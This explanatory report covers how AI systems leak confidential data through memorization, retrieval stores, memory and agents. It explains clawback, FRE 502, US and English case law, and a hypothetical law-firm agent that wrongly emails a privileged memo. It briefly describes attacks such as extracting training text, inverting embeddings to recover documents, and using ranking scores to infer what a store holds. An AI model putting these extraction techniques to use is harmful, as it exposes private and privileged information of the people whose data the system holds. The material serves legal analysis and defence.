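# Remedies when AI systems disclose information they were meant to withhold

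## What counts as a leak and what a remedy can undo

Companies, hospitals and law firms now use AI systems built on language models to search files, draft letters and send messages. These systems sometimes give out information that somebody meant to withhold from the recipient, such as a lawyer's advice, a medical record or a password. Such a disclosure is a leak, and so is one made by a person using these systems, such as an employee who pastes confidential source code into a public chatbot.

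Lawyers' main tool for dealing with misdirected documents is clawback, a demand that the recipient return, set aside or destroy material received by mistake. Computer scientists have added machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, and output filters, which check what a system produces before anyone receives it. One can't replace another, because clawback deals with the copy in an opponent's inbox, unlearning with a model trained on the document, and filters with output that nobody has received yet. The choice of remedy therefore depends on how the information got out, where it is now, what legal protection it had, and what its owner hopes to get back.

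### How information gets out

A model can reproduce its training data. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are the numbers inside it. Most of what the weights hold is general patterns, but some of it is close to a copy of the training data. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorization as encoding particular training sequences in the weights, and extraction as reproducing those sequences in the output. The usual test takes 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with the other 50.

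A match alone does not prove that a model memorized the text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) shows ChatGPT reproducing both a *Star Trek* quotation that was probably in its training data and a passage of original prose that was not. The paper measures how probable a model finds comparable text from outside its training data, and counts the suspect text as extracted only if its probability exceeds a threshold set from that baseline. Anyone who claims that a model has memorized their secret must first meet this test.

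The danger seems greater for some kinds of training than for others. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have overrated the risk from pre-training, the long initial training on huge amounts of mostly public text. They worry more about fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised collection that the model goes over more times. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested this on 26,306 German hospital discharge reports. They trained models to write follow-up plans from the reports, so patients' names appeared in the text the models read but never in the plans they learned to write. Then they gave each model the words before a name and the name's first letter. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning and 91 after it.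 Both counts covered only 15 distinct names, and the first 25 were presumably guesses, since the reports were private. In a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, the count fell from 83 to 48. Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to produce names it had no need to learn, but these figures don't show that it always increases leaks.

A model can disclose information it has not memorized by repeating text from its context, meaning the prompt and any files the system has supplied with it. Many business systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of private documents and adds the best-matching passages to the prompt for the model to answer from. If the store holds a document that the person asking should not see, the answer may quote it. Systems with a memory feature can also carry text from one session into another, and *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco,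 2026) notes that the second session may belong to a different user.

Agents can also leak information. An agent is a system in which a model works through a task in steps, using tools such as email, databases and web browsers, and it can send, post or publish what it finds. *AgentCIScope* (2026) opens with an example in which a human resources employee asks an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to send an update about a job candidate, drawing on Gmail and Google Docs, and the agent handles the material in a way that breaks the privacy norms of the situation. The paper judges such cases by contextual integrity, the idea that whether a flow of information is proper depends on who sends it, to whom, about whom and under what expectations. By that standard, an agent can leak a file even if it had permission to open it.

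Agents also leak information before they finish a task. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that a chatbot had one place for a check, the final answer. An agent exposes information in its search queries, instructions to tools, messages to other agents and notes to its own memory. Mireshghallah and Li sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data and only 2.0% with leakage by agents.

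### Where it sits afterwards

In an invented case, a law firm is defending a manufacturer in a contract dispute in a US federal court. One of the firm's partners writes a memo on the weak points of the defence. The memo also describes the client's secret coating process and names an employee at the client's German plant whose illness delayed a delivery. The firm's AI agent is told to email the hearing schedule to opposing counsel, and it attaches the memo as well.

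By then the memo was in several places. The agent had found it in the firm's retrieval store and sent its text to the company that runs the model, where it went into the logs. The firm had also fine-tuned a model on its own files, including the memo.

Opposing counsel has the email and may have saved the attached memo, forwarded it to a client or backed it up. A lawyer who has read the memo will also remember it.

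How long the provider keeps its copy depends on the service. OpenAI tells developers that its abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, last up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it. Uploaded files, retrieval stores and fine-tuning jobs stay until the customer deletes them. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same 30 days for ordinary developer traffic and up to two years for exchanges that the company's safety classifiers flag.

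Some business customers get zero data retention, which OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes as keeping no prompts or responses after processing a request, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's hosted files, retrieval stores and fine-tuning jobs do not qualify. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), the company has kept prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models for 30 days since June 9, 2026, even for customers who previously had zero retention. Courts can lengthen any of these periods. Mireshghallah and Li cite a federal order of May 2025 that made OpenAI preserve consumer conversations that users had deleted.

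Along with the memo's text, the retrieval store holds an embedding of each passage, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and makes it searchable. Lahjouji and Colaco report that attackers can invert embeddings to recover the text, and that the scores used to rank search results can reveal whether a given document is in the store. A firm that deletes the file therefore also needs to remove the memo's entries from the index.

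Information is hard to remove from a model's weights. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress that nobody can find the memo in the weights and delete it, as they could in a database, because training has blended its influence with that of the rest of the training data.

The last kind of copy is a public one, and there may be none. Public copies would appear if opposing counsel filed the memo in an open court record, or if someone at the firm shared a chat about it through a link that search engines could index. More than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok became searchable through such links.

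### What the law protects, and how protection ends

The memo contains matter of several legal kinds, and one mistaken email affects each of them differently.

Privilege is the right to keep communications with a lawyer, or material prepared for litigation, out of an opponent's hands and out of evidence. US lawyers treat these as two doctrines. The Victim Rights Law Center's *Attorney Client Privilege Work Product and Confidentiality* (2023) explains that attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between attorney and client, while the work-product doctrine covers what an attorney or the attorney's representative prepares in anticipation of litigation. The partner's memo could well fall under both. In *Upjohn Company et al., Petitioners, v. United States et al*, the U.S. Supreme Court said the purpose of attorney-client privilege is to encourage full and frank communication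 between lawyers and clients. Because the privilege depends on confidentiality, disclosure can end it, which is called waiver. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Attorney-Client Privilege Considerations for Family Businesses* (2021) warns that even a mistaken disclosure may cause waiver, depending on the circumstances and the governing law. In US federal proceedings, Federal Rule of Evidence 502 sets out when it does.

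The coating process may be a trade secret. The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) defines a trade secret as information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* states that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no obligation to protect it loses the property right, so the firm would want to show that opposing counsel had such an obligation. The statute also covers some accidental disclosures. A person misappropriates a trade secret by using or disclosing it without consent if, before materially changing their position, they knew or had reason to know that it was a trade secret and that they had learned it "by accident or mistake". The firm therefore has good reason to send a notice quickly.

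A duty of confidence is looser than trade secret protection and harder to destroy by accident. The High Court set out the English test in *Coco v Clark*: the information must be confidential in nature, the recipient must have received it in circumstances that imply an obligation, and there must be unauthorised use to the detriment of the person who gave it. The duty generally ends once the information is public. In July 2026, Lord Justice Arnold considered in *Illiquidx v Altana Wealth* how widely information must spread before that happens. An advisory firm had sent an investment idea to more than 200 potential investors, and its former partners argued that this had put the idea in the public domain. The court rejected their argument. According to Mishcon de Reya's *When does confidential information cease to be confidential?* (2026), the court asked whether the information was generally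 accessible and gave much less weight to the number of recipients. It helped that the documents were marked confidential and that no competitor had obtained the idea. A memo emailed to one opponent is far from generally accessible, so an English duty of confidence might survive an email that put an American trade secret at risk.

Personal data, by contrast, does not have to be secret. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines it as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so the employee's illness remains personal data however many people have read about it. The leak changes who holds the data and whether they have any lawful ground to hold it. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, to demand erasure. Many researchers interpret it as covering models trained on the data, but Bogen and colleagues describe that interpretation as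 still open to debate.

### What a remedy could aim at

After the email has gone, the firm may want to restore the memo's legal status, so that the other side cannot use it in evidence even though they have read it. It may also want the copies destroyed, and it will want to prevent a repeat by the agent or the fine-tuned model. The client or a regulator may want somebody held liable.

A remedy can achieve one of these aims without the others. A judge can rule that the memo is still privileged while a copy remains in the provider's logs, and the provider can delete its logs without affecting whether privilege was waived. Compensation does not make the information secret again. The table matches the main remedies to the aims they could serve, but does not rate how well they serve them.

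| Remedy | What it acts on | Aim it could serve |
|---|---|---|
| Clawback | The recipient's copies, and the recipient's freedom to use them | Restore legal status; destroy copies |
| Non-waiver order: a US court order that disclosure in a case waives no privilege there or in other proceedings | The memo's standing as evidence | Restore legal status |
| Protective order (a court's limits on the use of confidential material in a case) or a confidentiality contract | The conduct of recipients and providers | Destroy copies; stop a repeat; give grounds for a penalty |
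| Deletion from logs and retrieval stores | Stored text and embeddings | Destroy copies; stop a repeat |
| Machine unlearning | The weights of a trained model | Destroy copies, so far as weights hold any; stop a repeat |
| Output filter | What the system is about to send | Stop a repeat |
| Damages, fines and court sanctions | The party at fault | Compensate or punish |

Several of these measures have to be in place before a leak happens, because a contract binds only those who have signed it and a filter catches only what passes through it after someone has switched it on. The oldest precaution is privilege review, in which lawyers check documents and hold back the privileged ones before handing over the rest.

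A reviewer and an output filter both have to pick out a few sensitive items from many harmless ones. Recall and precision measure how well each does this. Recall is the share of sensitive items that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are sensitive.

Suppose the firm must hand over documents from a set of 10,000, of which 200 are privileged. Its reviewers flag 250, and 160 of those are privileged. Recall is 160 out of 200, or 80%, and precision is 160 out of 250, or 64%. The reviewers have wrongly held back 90 documents and let 40 privileged ones through. They have still classified 9,870 of the 10,000 documents correctly, so their accuracy is 98.7% even though they missed a fifth of the privileged documents. They could have reached perfect recall by flagging everything, but precision would then have dropped to 2% and the other side would have received nothing.

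## Legal rules for taking back disclosed information, and how courts apply them

Opposing counsel now has the partner's memo, and the firm will start by writing to ask for it back. In a US federal court, the effect of that letter depends on two sets of rules. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern what a recipient must do with a document while the two sides dispute whether it is privileged, and the Federal Rules of Evidence govern whether it still is. Opposing counsel could lock the memo away the day the letter arrives and still use it at trial a year later if a judge finds that the manufacturer lost the privilege.

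### Federal Rule of Evidence 502

Before Congress enacted Rule 502 in September 2008, federal courts disagreed about whether accidentally disclosing a privileged document waived the privilege. According to the explanatory note to the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 502. Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product; Limitations on Waiver*, a few courts held that only an intentional disclosure could waive privilege, and a few found waiver after any disclosure, however careful the sender had been. Most considered how careful the sender had been and how soon it asked for the document back, and the drafters chose this middle approach. They also wanted to reduce litigation costs. Lawyers checked each record before handing it over, even in cases with millions of records, because they feared that one mistake could waive privilege for every document on the same subject.

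Rule 502(a) removes most of that fear. If a disclosure in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency waives privilege, the waiver extends to other documents only when it was intentional, the documents concern the same subject, and fairness requires a court to consider them together. An accidental disclosure can therefore waive privilege only for the disclosed document itself. The manufacturer might lose privilege for the memo, but it would keep privilege for the rest of the firm's advice on the contract.

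Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), a disclosure does not waive privilege if it was inadvertent, the holder of the privilege took reasonable steps to prevent it, and the holder promptly took reasonable steps to correct the error. The holder must prove all three. The drafting committee wrote that courts deciding what is reasonable may consider how many documents a party had to review and how little time it had. The committee added that a party that screens its documents with "advanced analytical software applications and linguistic tools" may have taken reasonable steps to prevent disclosure, depending on the circumstances. The party need not check the documents again after handing them over, but it must follow up any obvious sign that a privileged one was disclosed by mistake.

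Rule 502(c) covers documents that a party disclosed in a state court case and that later come up in a federal one. Unless the state court has issued an order on waiver, the federal judge applies whichever law, state or federal, better protects the privilege.

Rule 502(d) lets a party avoid an inquiry into how careful it was. A federal judge may order that disclosure connected with the litigation pending before the court does not waive privilege or work-product protection. The order holds in every other federal and state proceeding, even against people who were not involved in the case. It does not require the parties' agreement, and it can provide for the return of documents however careless the sender was. The committee had in mind "quick peek" arrangements, in which one side looks through the other's files before anyone has reviewed them for privilege.

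Such an order cannot settle the effect of a separate disclosure of the same information in another proceeding. Rule 502 also covers only attorney-client privilege and work product, so it does not apply to the coating process or the German employee's illness.

Under Rule 502(e), the parties can agree on the effect of a disclosure, but the agreement binds only them unless a judge makes it part of an order. The Evidence Rules Committee took the same position when it sent the draft rule for public comment. Suppose the firm and its opponent agree that the memo is still privileged, and a supplier then sues the manufacturer in another court over the same coating. The supplier did not sign the agreement, so it can argue that the email waived the privilege. If a federal judge had put the agreement into a Rule 502(d) order, the supplier could not make that argument in any American court.

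### What the recipient has to do

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(5)(B) applies when a party says it mistakenly produced privileged information in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which the two sides must give each other relevant documents. The sender tells the recipient that it claims privilege and explains why. The recipient must then promptly return, destroy or sequester the document and any copies (sequestering means storing them where nobody working on the case can read them). Until a judge resolves the claim, the sender must preserve the document, and the recipient may not use or disclose its contents. If the recipient has already passed them on, it must take reasonable steps to get them back.

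The recipient may dispute the sender's claim by giving the document to the judge under seal and asking for a decision. Its lawyers often argue that the sender has waived the privilege. The rule restricts use of the document only until the court decides that question under Rule 502.

A lawyer may also have to act before the sender has noticed anything. The American Bar Association publishes model rules of professional conduct, which each state adapts for its own lawyers. Under the ABA's *Rule 4.4(b)*, a lawyer who receives a document and knows or reasonably should know that it was sent inadvertently must promptly notify the sender. The American Inns of Court's *Do They Know They Produced That?* notes that the model rule requires nothing more of the recipient, though some states do. In Arizona, according to *Receipt of Inadvertently Transmitted Documents*, the lawyer must also preserve the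 status quo for a reasonable time so that the sender can seek protection. In a state that has adopted only the model rule, a lawyer could read the entire memo and still comply with Rule 4.4(b) by promptly notifying the sender.

How soon an opponent reports a disclosure can vary widely. In the two recent cases where judges examined the sender's precautions most closely, one recipient notified the sender after six days and the other after about fourteen months.

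### How much care is enough

The three-part test in Rule 502(b) replaced a looser one. Many courts had followed *Lois Sportswear v. Levi Strauss*, a 1985 New York decision, and weighed the precautions against disclosure, the time taken to correct the error, the scope of discovery, the extent of the disclosure and overall fairness. No single factor was decisive, so excellent precautions could make up for a slow response.

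New York's federal judges still use the *Lois* factors, but they can no longer weigh them against one another. In *United States of America v. Max McDermott* (August 2026), Judge Arun Subramanian explained that a court may consider the factors when it decides whether a party has met each element of Rule 502(b), but a party that fails any element loses the privilege.

The documents in that case belonged to Arena, a group of investment companies that had lent McDermott $10 million for two real estate businesses. Arena concluded that McDermott had misused the money, sued in state court and reported the matter to federal prosecutors. In December 2024 it voluntarily gave the prosecutors about 22,000 documents, more than 5,400 of which turned out to be privileged. The prosecutors indicted McDermott in September 2025 and gave the documents to the defence, as criminal procedure requires. Arena learned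 of its mistake on February 9, 2026, when the government told it that McDermott wanted to use eleven of the documents in other litigation. Arena sent a clawback letter within 24 hours.

The problem began with the instructions Arena's lawyers gave their search vendor. The lawyers had a list of terms that suggested privilege, but they told the vendor to mark a document as not privileged if it also contained one of seven other terms, such as McDermott's name or the names of his lawyers. This made some sense, since an email that Arena had sent to McDermott could hardly be a secret from him. But the vendor searched the whole text of each email, when it could have searched only the address fields. The search therefore also matched messages in which Arena's own lawyers discussed McDermott, whom Arena had by then been suing for more than two years. Arena produced roughly 1,900 messages between itself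 and the outside lawyers conducting the review.

Subramanian adopted the view of McDermott's expert, Maura Grossman, that a search that marks too many documents as privileged is unlikely to release a privileged one, whereas a search that marks too many as safe can release thousands. Arena used the instruction to decide which documents to send, though the law firm Steptoe suggests it might have been sensible as an intermediate step to pick out documents for someone to look at again.

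A check could still have caught the mistake. One of Arena's lawyers asked for a sample of 50 documents from the set marked as safe. Grossman calculated that the sample should have contained about 12 privileged documents, and that a random sample would contain none only about once in a million tries. Arena produced no statement from that lawyer confirming that anyone had read the sample. Subramanian concluded that the reviewer either lacked proper training or supervision or had never done the check. The production was voluntary and had no deadline, which also counted against Arena.

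Arena replied that nobody can avoid every error in a large review. Judge Subramanian accepted that, but considered how large this error was. He calculated that 24% of the documents Arena had produced were privileged, rejecting Arena's preferred figure of 2.42%, which was a share of all the documents it had searched. Grossman, an expert for the other side, put the usual rate with proper checks at well below 1%. Arena's rate was so far above this that a more generous estimate would hardly have helped. Subramanian also cited cases in which courts had held much smaller proportions against the sender, including one with about 200 documents out of 70,000, but he stressed that the ratio alone does not decide the matter.

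Some of Arena's precautions were reasonable. It had told its lawyers to withhold privileged material, supplied a thorough list of search terms and hired a specialist vendor. It had also stated in its covering letter that any accidental disclosure would not be a waiver. But Subramanian read the rule as requiring "steps that are reasonable in the aggregate", and he compared Arena to a skydiver who wears a helmet and harness but never checks that there is a parachute in the pack. Blaming the people it had hired did not excuse Arena. Because its precautions were inadequate, the judge did not have to decide whether the next-day letter was prompt. Under the *Lois* test, the letter would have helped Arena, but probably not enough, since a quarter of the production was privileged.

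Wilson Aerospace, which is suing Boeing over the alleged misappropriation of its intellectual property, was held to have waived privilege despite a much lower error rate. On November 4, 2025, Wilson delivered 31,393 documents from a hard drive. About 2% were privileged, according to Berman's *Privilege Waived Because Pre-Production Measures Were Not Shown to Be Reasonable*. Six days later, Boeing told Wilson it had found 181 documents that looked privileged, most of them in folders named "Lawsuit" and "Lawsuit Research". Wilson eventually claimed privilege over 576 documents.

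Under an agreed protective order, Wilson's disclosure would not count as a waiver if Wilson identified the privileged documents as soon as reasonably possible and asked in writing for their destruction. Wilson also had to supply a log of them within seven days of giving notice. For about two weeks it identified no documents, not even from the list that Boeing had compiled. In February 2026 Judge John Chun, of the federal court for western Washington, held that Wilson had not followed the order and so had to rely on Rule 502(b) instead.

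Wilson told the court that, as a precaution, it had searched for lawyers' names, email addresses and firm domains. It cited no evidence for this and had refused to give Boeing the search terms, claiming they were work product. Chun wrote that such a search would not be enough alone, and that adding "attorney client" or "privilege" would have caught at least 82 of the documents. Sidley's *Notable Cases and Events in eDiscovery* (2026) adds that Wilson's lawyer described a manual review that had removed 1,500 documents, but the description covered only drawings, diagrams and other trade secret material. Wilson may have taken more precautions than it could prove. A party that wants to rely on Rule 502(b) has to keep a record of its precautions so that it can prove them to the judge.

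### How the wording of an order decides a case

Arena had no non-waiver order, and when it sent its documents there was not yet a criminal case in which a judge could have made one. Amazon's recent disputes show how much difference an order can make, and how much its effect depends on its wording. Chun also decided these disputes, which makes them easier to compare with Arena's, but the comparison reflects only one trial judge's approach.

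After plaintiffs in several antitrust class actions challenged Amazon's claims of privilege, Amazon rechecked the documents it had withheld and released some of them. Three of these, including one that was partly redacted, later appeared in the plaintiffs' motion for class certification, and Amazon asked for them back within a week. In *De Coster v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2025), Judge Chun of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused the request. An early order had provided simply that producing documents would not waive privilege, but a later protective order covered "inadvertently" produced material and invoked Rule 502(b). Chun held that the later, more specific order governed documents that Amazon had reviewed before releasing them.

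Amazon then lost on the question of inadvertence, which courts define in two ways. Some ask only whether the party meant to produce the document or did so by mistake. Others also consider the number of documents, the review procedure and what the party did afterwards. Chun took the narrower approach. Amazon had told the court that more than 200 lawyers examined documents individually in the second review, so he treated the release as a decision that Amazon later regretted.

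Amazon argued that a tired reviewer had misjudged dense documents, which is a mistake by any ordinary standard. A reviewer who clears a privileged memo intends to release it, but only because they are wrong about what it is. The argument has some force. If an error of judgment during review never counts as inadvertent, Rule 502(b) covers very little, since most of the precautions relevant under it are meant to prevent such errors. Chun answered that a party should not be able to disown a considered choice once it sees how the other side uses the document. He distinguished a California case in which Apple had recovered documents after re-reviewing 54,000 in a few weeks, whereas Amazon had taken eight months over about 100,000.

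In *New District Court Ruling Would Effectively Eliminate Clawbacks of Privileged Documents*, the law firm Gibson Dunn criticised the decision. The title overstates the effect, since a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, but the concern is reasonable. Careful review helps a party prove that it took reasonable steps, but on Chun's reading it also makes it harder to prove that the release was accidental. The Ninth Circuit, the appeal court for the western states, refused to intervene in June 2025, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2025). Appeal courts seldom intervene mid-case, so the refusal does not mean that the court approved of Chun's reasoning.

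That September, Chun faced much the same problem in the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust suit against Amazon and let the company take the documents back. The *Order Regarding Discovery of Electronically Stored Information* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, provided that producing documents would waive no privilege, "whether inadvertent or otherwise", and that Rule 502(b) did not apply. According to eDiscovery Today's *Two out of Three Clawback Requests Granted for Amazon* (2025), the FTC and its co-plaintiffs argued that Amazon had released these documents deliberately after a second review, as in *De Coster*. Chun replied that the order gave Amazon a "free hand". The plaintiffs also suspected that Amazon disliked testimony about the documents, but as the law firm Fredrikson notes, they did not claim that Amazon had used the documents itself,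 for instance by citing them in a filing, which could have changed the result.

The order did not protect another group of documents, which Amazon had given the FTC during the investigation that preceded the suit. The parties later agreed to deem these documents produced in the litigation "solely as a matter of convenience". Chun held that this language was too vague to apply such a powerful order retroactively, so Rule 502(b) applied. Because Amazon had never properly argued that the original disclosure was inadvertent, it had to hand the documents over again. Koenig (2025) reported in *Amazon Still Can't Claw Back FTC Probe Documents* that Chun refused in December to reconsider.

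Amazon did recover two documents that the plaintiffs had put to witnesses in depositions, which are interviews under oath before trial. Its lawyers had let questioning continue for up to three and a half hours before formally objecting, but Chun found this soon enough because they objected before the depositions ended. Parties that lost the privilege in earlier cases had waited days, weeks or months to object.

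A broad order therefore protects even a deliberate release that a party later regrets, while a vague one may leave the party to prove every element of Rule 502(b). The wording that made the difference in the FTC case is easy to add, but it is harder to ensure that no later agreement narrows it and that it covers documents already disclosed.

### England looks at the recipient

In English courts, a party that has inspected a privileged document because of an opponent's mistake may use it only with the court's permission, under rule 31.20 of *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998* (1998). A similar rule covers the Business and Property Courts, as Hill Dickinson's *It’s a lottery! Use of inadvertently disclosed documents in litigation* explains. Judges often give permission, although the rule seems more protective than the American ones. They mainly consider whether the mistake was obvious. According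 to Mondaq's *Court considers issues relating to inadvertent disclosure*, a mistake is obvious if the solicitor who received the document realised there had been one, or if a reasonable solicitor would have.

The recipient starts with an advantage, because a party may assume its opponent meant to disclose what it disclosed. JD Supra reports that the Court of Appeal began from this position in litigation between the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) and the Tchenguiz brothers. A judge had found an obvious mistake, partly because the disclosure was so large and complex that errors were likely. The SFO had also reserved its rights in covering letters. The Court of Appeal disagreed with the judge and let the Tchenguiz parties use three documents.

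The High Court applied these principles to a much larger error in *New Lottery v Gambling Commission* (2025), a dispute over the licence to run the National Lottery. The Commission had disclosed more than 4,000 wholly or partly privileged documents with missing or incomplete redactions, and 128 were still in dispute at the hearing. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Guidance on inadvertent disclosure of privileged material in large-scale disclosure exercises* (2025), junior reviewers had gone through the documents first and passed difficult ones to a core team of solicitors. In deciding whose reaction mattered, Mrs Justice Jefford gave more weight to the core team's view.

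Jefford let the claimants use some documents and barred others. She did not expect the claimants to work out which of the Commission's many employees were lawyers, but they should have recognised advice from its General Counsel or outside solicitors. Disclosing a document that was marked as privileged, or that openly summarised legal advice, was an obvious mistake. If one version of a document appeared to contain advice, a reasonable solicitor would have compared it with at least one other version. If the Commission had redacted the passage in the other version, it had probably released the first by accident.

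A good review process helps the sender in America but can hurt the sender in England, because a reasonable solicitor may assume that an experienced firm running a sophisticated review meant to release what it released. Arena's faulty search might have mattered less in an English court, where the judge would have asked how the emails looked to McDermott's lawyers. Almost anyone would think that a company had released messages with its own lawyers about the opponent they are suing by mistake.

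Courts are more willing to intervene when someone accidentally discloses a privileged document outside the litigation process than during it. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2014), the court will normally intervene in these cases unless the document has entered the public domain. The sender relies on the law of confidence.

### Confidential material that is not privileged

The manufacturer needs a different remedy for its coating process, because Rule 502 and Rule 26(b)(5)(B) do not protect trade secrets as such. A company can ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. In England, a claimant who shows that the recipient owes a duty of confidence can ask the judge to forbid use or disclosure of the information and to order the recipient to hand over or destroy any copies. The claimant can also seek compensation or a share of the recipient's profits.

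In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets federal judges forbid actual or threatened misappropriation of trade secrets. They can also award damages for the owner's loss and for any of the wrongdoer's gains not already counted in that loss. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, they can add up to twice that amount. The law applies to an accidental recipient only if that person knew, or had reason to know, that the information was a trade secret and that it was disclosed by mistake. A clawback letter that mentions only privilege may therefore not be enough, so the sender should also state both facts.

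These remedies work only while some confidentiality remains to protect. In the *Spycatcher* litigation, the British government tried to stop newspapers from printing the memoirs of a former intelligence officer. In 1988 the House of Lords refused a permanent injunction because the book was already on sale around the world. Similarly, in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeal court reversed a preliminary injunction over software for unscrambling DVDs because the code had spread so widely online that it was probably no longer secret. The court added, however, that a posting need not destroy a trade secret if it is obscure or brief enough that the relevant people never learn of it.

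### What the rules leave untouched

Even a successful clawback does not remove what the recipient has learned. Opposing counsel can delete the memo and still remember which arguments the partner thought were weak. Counsel may not quote the memo, but it would be hard to prove that a well-aimed question to a witness came from it rather than from ordinary preparation. Judges can respond strongly by removing the lawyers from the case, as the California Supreme Court approved in *Rico v. Mitsubishi Motors* (2007) after a lawyer studied an opponent's confidential notes and used them against its experts. Removal punishes the lawyer and protects the rest of the trial, but the client may already know what the notes said.

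Disclosed documents can also spread beyond the first recipient. In *McDermott*, they went from Arena to the prosecutors and then to the person Arena was suing. In *New Lottery*, the claimants' solicitors had shown some documents to people at their client companies by the time the Commission understood the scale of its error. Rule 26(b)(5)(B) requires a party to try to retrieve what it passed on, but it gives no direct power over a person outside the case who refuses to return a copy.

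A Rule 502(d) order prevents people outside the lawsuit from arguing waiver in an American court, but it does not require them to delete anything, and it does not bind foreign courts. If the memo reached a German court or regulator, local law would decide what happened to it. Rule 26(b)(5)(B) does not cover the logs of the company that runs the firm's AI model, because that company is not a party to the lawsuit. The firm must rely on its contract with that company instead.

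The recipient's own AI tools can also make the rule hard to apply. If opposing counsel had put the memo into a searchable document store, the stored version would be one of the "copies" that the rule requires a party to return, sequester or destroy, and the party could find and remove it. If counsel had also used the memo to fine-tune a model, it is much less clear whether the altered weights would count as a copy, or how anyone would sequester them without taking the model out of use.

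### When the sender is an AI agent

None of the decisions above involved an AI agent as the sender, so the analysis below is about how their reasoning might apply to the hypothetical law firm, whose agent attached the memo to an email about a hearing schedule.

Opposing counsel might first object that the rules do not apply. Rule 26(b)(5)(B) covers information produced in discovery, and an attachment to a scheduling email may not qualify. Rule 502(b) is broader, covering any disclosure "made in a federal proceeding". An email between the lawyers about a hearing in their case probably qualifies, but the firm could not rely on that.

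The firm should find it fairly easy to show inadvertence, because under Chun's approach the question is what the party intended, and nobody at the firm decided to release the memo. Opposing counsel could argue that the agent examined the files and selected the memo, much as Amazon's reviewers selected theirs. The comparison is weak, because Amazon had asked its reviewers to decide which documents to release, while the firm had asked its agent only to send a schedule. It would be stronger if the firm had put the agent in charge of privilege review. A wrong decision by the agent might then look like the judgment call that caused Amazon to lose.

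The parties would mostly argue about whether the firm took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure. The firm could point out that Rule 502's drafters accepted that using advanced software might be enough. But they were describing software that screens documents before release, whereas the agent released the information itself. The firm would have to show what safeguards limited what the agent could send outside the firm.

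*McDermott* suggests that a judge would look at how the firm decided which files the agent could read. Arena wrongly treated documents as safe whenever a broad rule matched them. A firm makes a similar choice when it gives an agent access to every file except those in folders marked as privileged, because the agent can then send any memo saved in the wrong place. It is safer to give the agent only the files its task requires. An agent sending out a hearing schedule, for example, needs the court calendar and an address book. If it could also read the partner's memo, the firm would have to explain why.

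Arena also failed to check its results. For an agent, the firm could do the equivalent by testing it on harmless documents before letting it write to outsiders, then having a person or a separate program check each outgoing attachment. A lawyer could have looked at this email in a few seconds, and there was no deadline to excuse skipping that check. The firm could not blame the company that supplied the agent, just as Arena could not blame its lawyers and their vendor. The memo's clear label would not help the firm either. Carlton Fields describes a case from a federal court in Washington State in which an insurer lost privilege over an adjuster's notes after the adjuster sent them out by mistake, even though the adjuster had personally marked them as privileged. Carlton Fields recommended that adjusters check a file for privileged material before sending it to anyone outside, and a firm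 could apply the same advice to an agent.

The proportion of privileged documents, which counted heavily against Arena, would be less useful here. Opposing counsel could say that the agent sent two attachments, one of them privileged, while the firm would prefer to count the thousands of emails the agent had sent without trouble. Subramanian's method of counting documents produced does not settle which total is right, since it assumes a single large production. A judge would probably care more about whether the risk was foreseeable when the firm set up the agent, and each published account of an agent leaking files makes that harder to deny.

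On these principles, the firm would probably lose the privilege if it had given the agent unrestricted access to its files and let it send email unchecked. It would have a good case for keeping the privilege if it had limited the agent's access, tested it and put a working check on attachments, but the agent had still sent the memo. Wilson's experience shows that the firm would need evidence of these precautions, such as the agent's permissions on that day, the test results and the log of what the check examined.

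The last element, a prompt attempt to put things right, depends partly on when the firm found out. A person who sends the wrong attachment often notices within minutes. If nobody reads what the agent sends, the mistake may stay hidden until opposing counsel mentions it, and Rule 4.4(b) requires them to do so only if they know or should know of the error. A memo on the weaknesses of the defence, attached to a hearing schedule, would be an obvious mistake, so an English judge would probably stop its use without asking how the firm had configured its agent. An American judge might ask whether the agent's log contained an obvious sign of the mistake that the firm should have followed up. The firm would struggle to argue that it kept the log to prove its care but had no reason to read it.

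A non-waiver order would spare the firm most of these questions if its wording covers the ways agents disclose information. The Western District of Washington's order in the FTC case covers the "production" of documents in the proceeding. Opposing counsel could argue that an agent that attaches a file to a routine email has not produced anything. Rule 502(d) allows a broader order, covering any "disclosure connected with the litigation". A firm that lets agents write to its opponents should ask the judge to use those words.

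## Orders and contracts covering confidential material given to AI systems

The law firm's agent sent the partner's memo first to the company that runs the model, as part of a prompt, and then to opposing counsel by email. If giving a document to an AI tool counts as disclosing it, the firm had disclosed the memo before the email went out. American judges began to rule on that question in February 2026, and they have disagreed.

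### Whether a prompt is a disclosure

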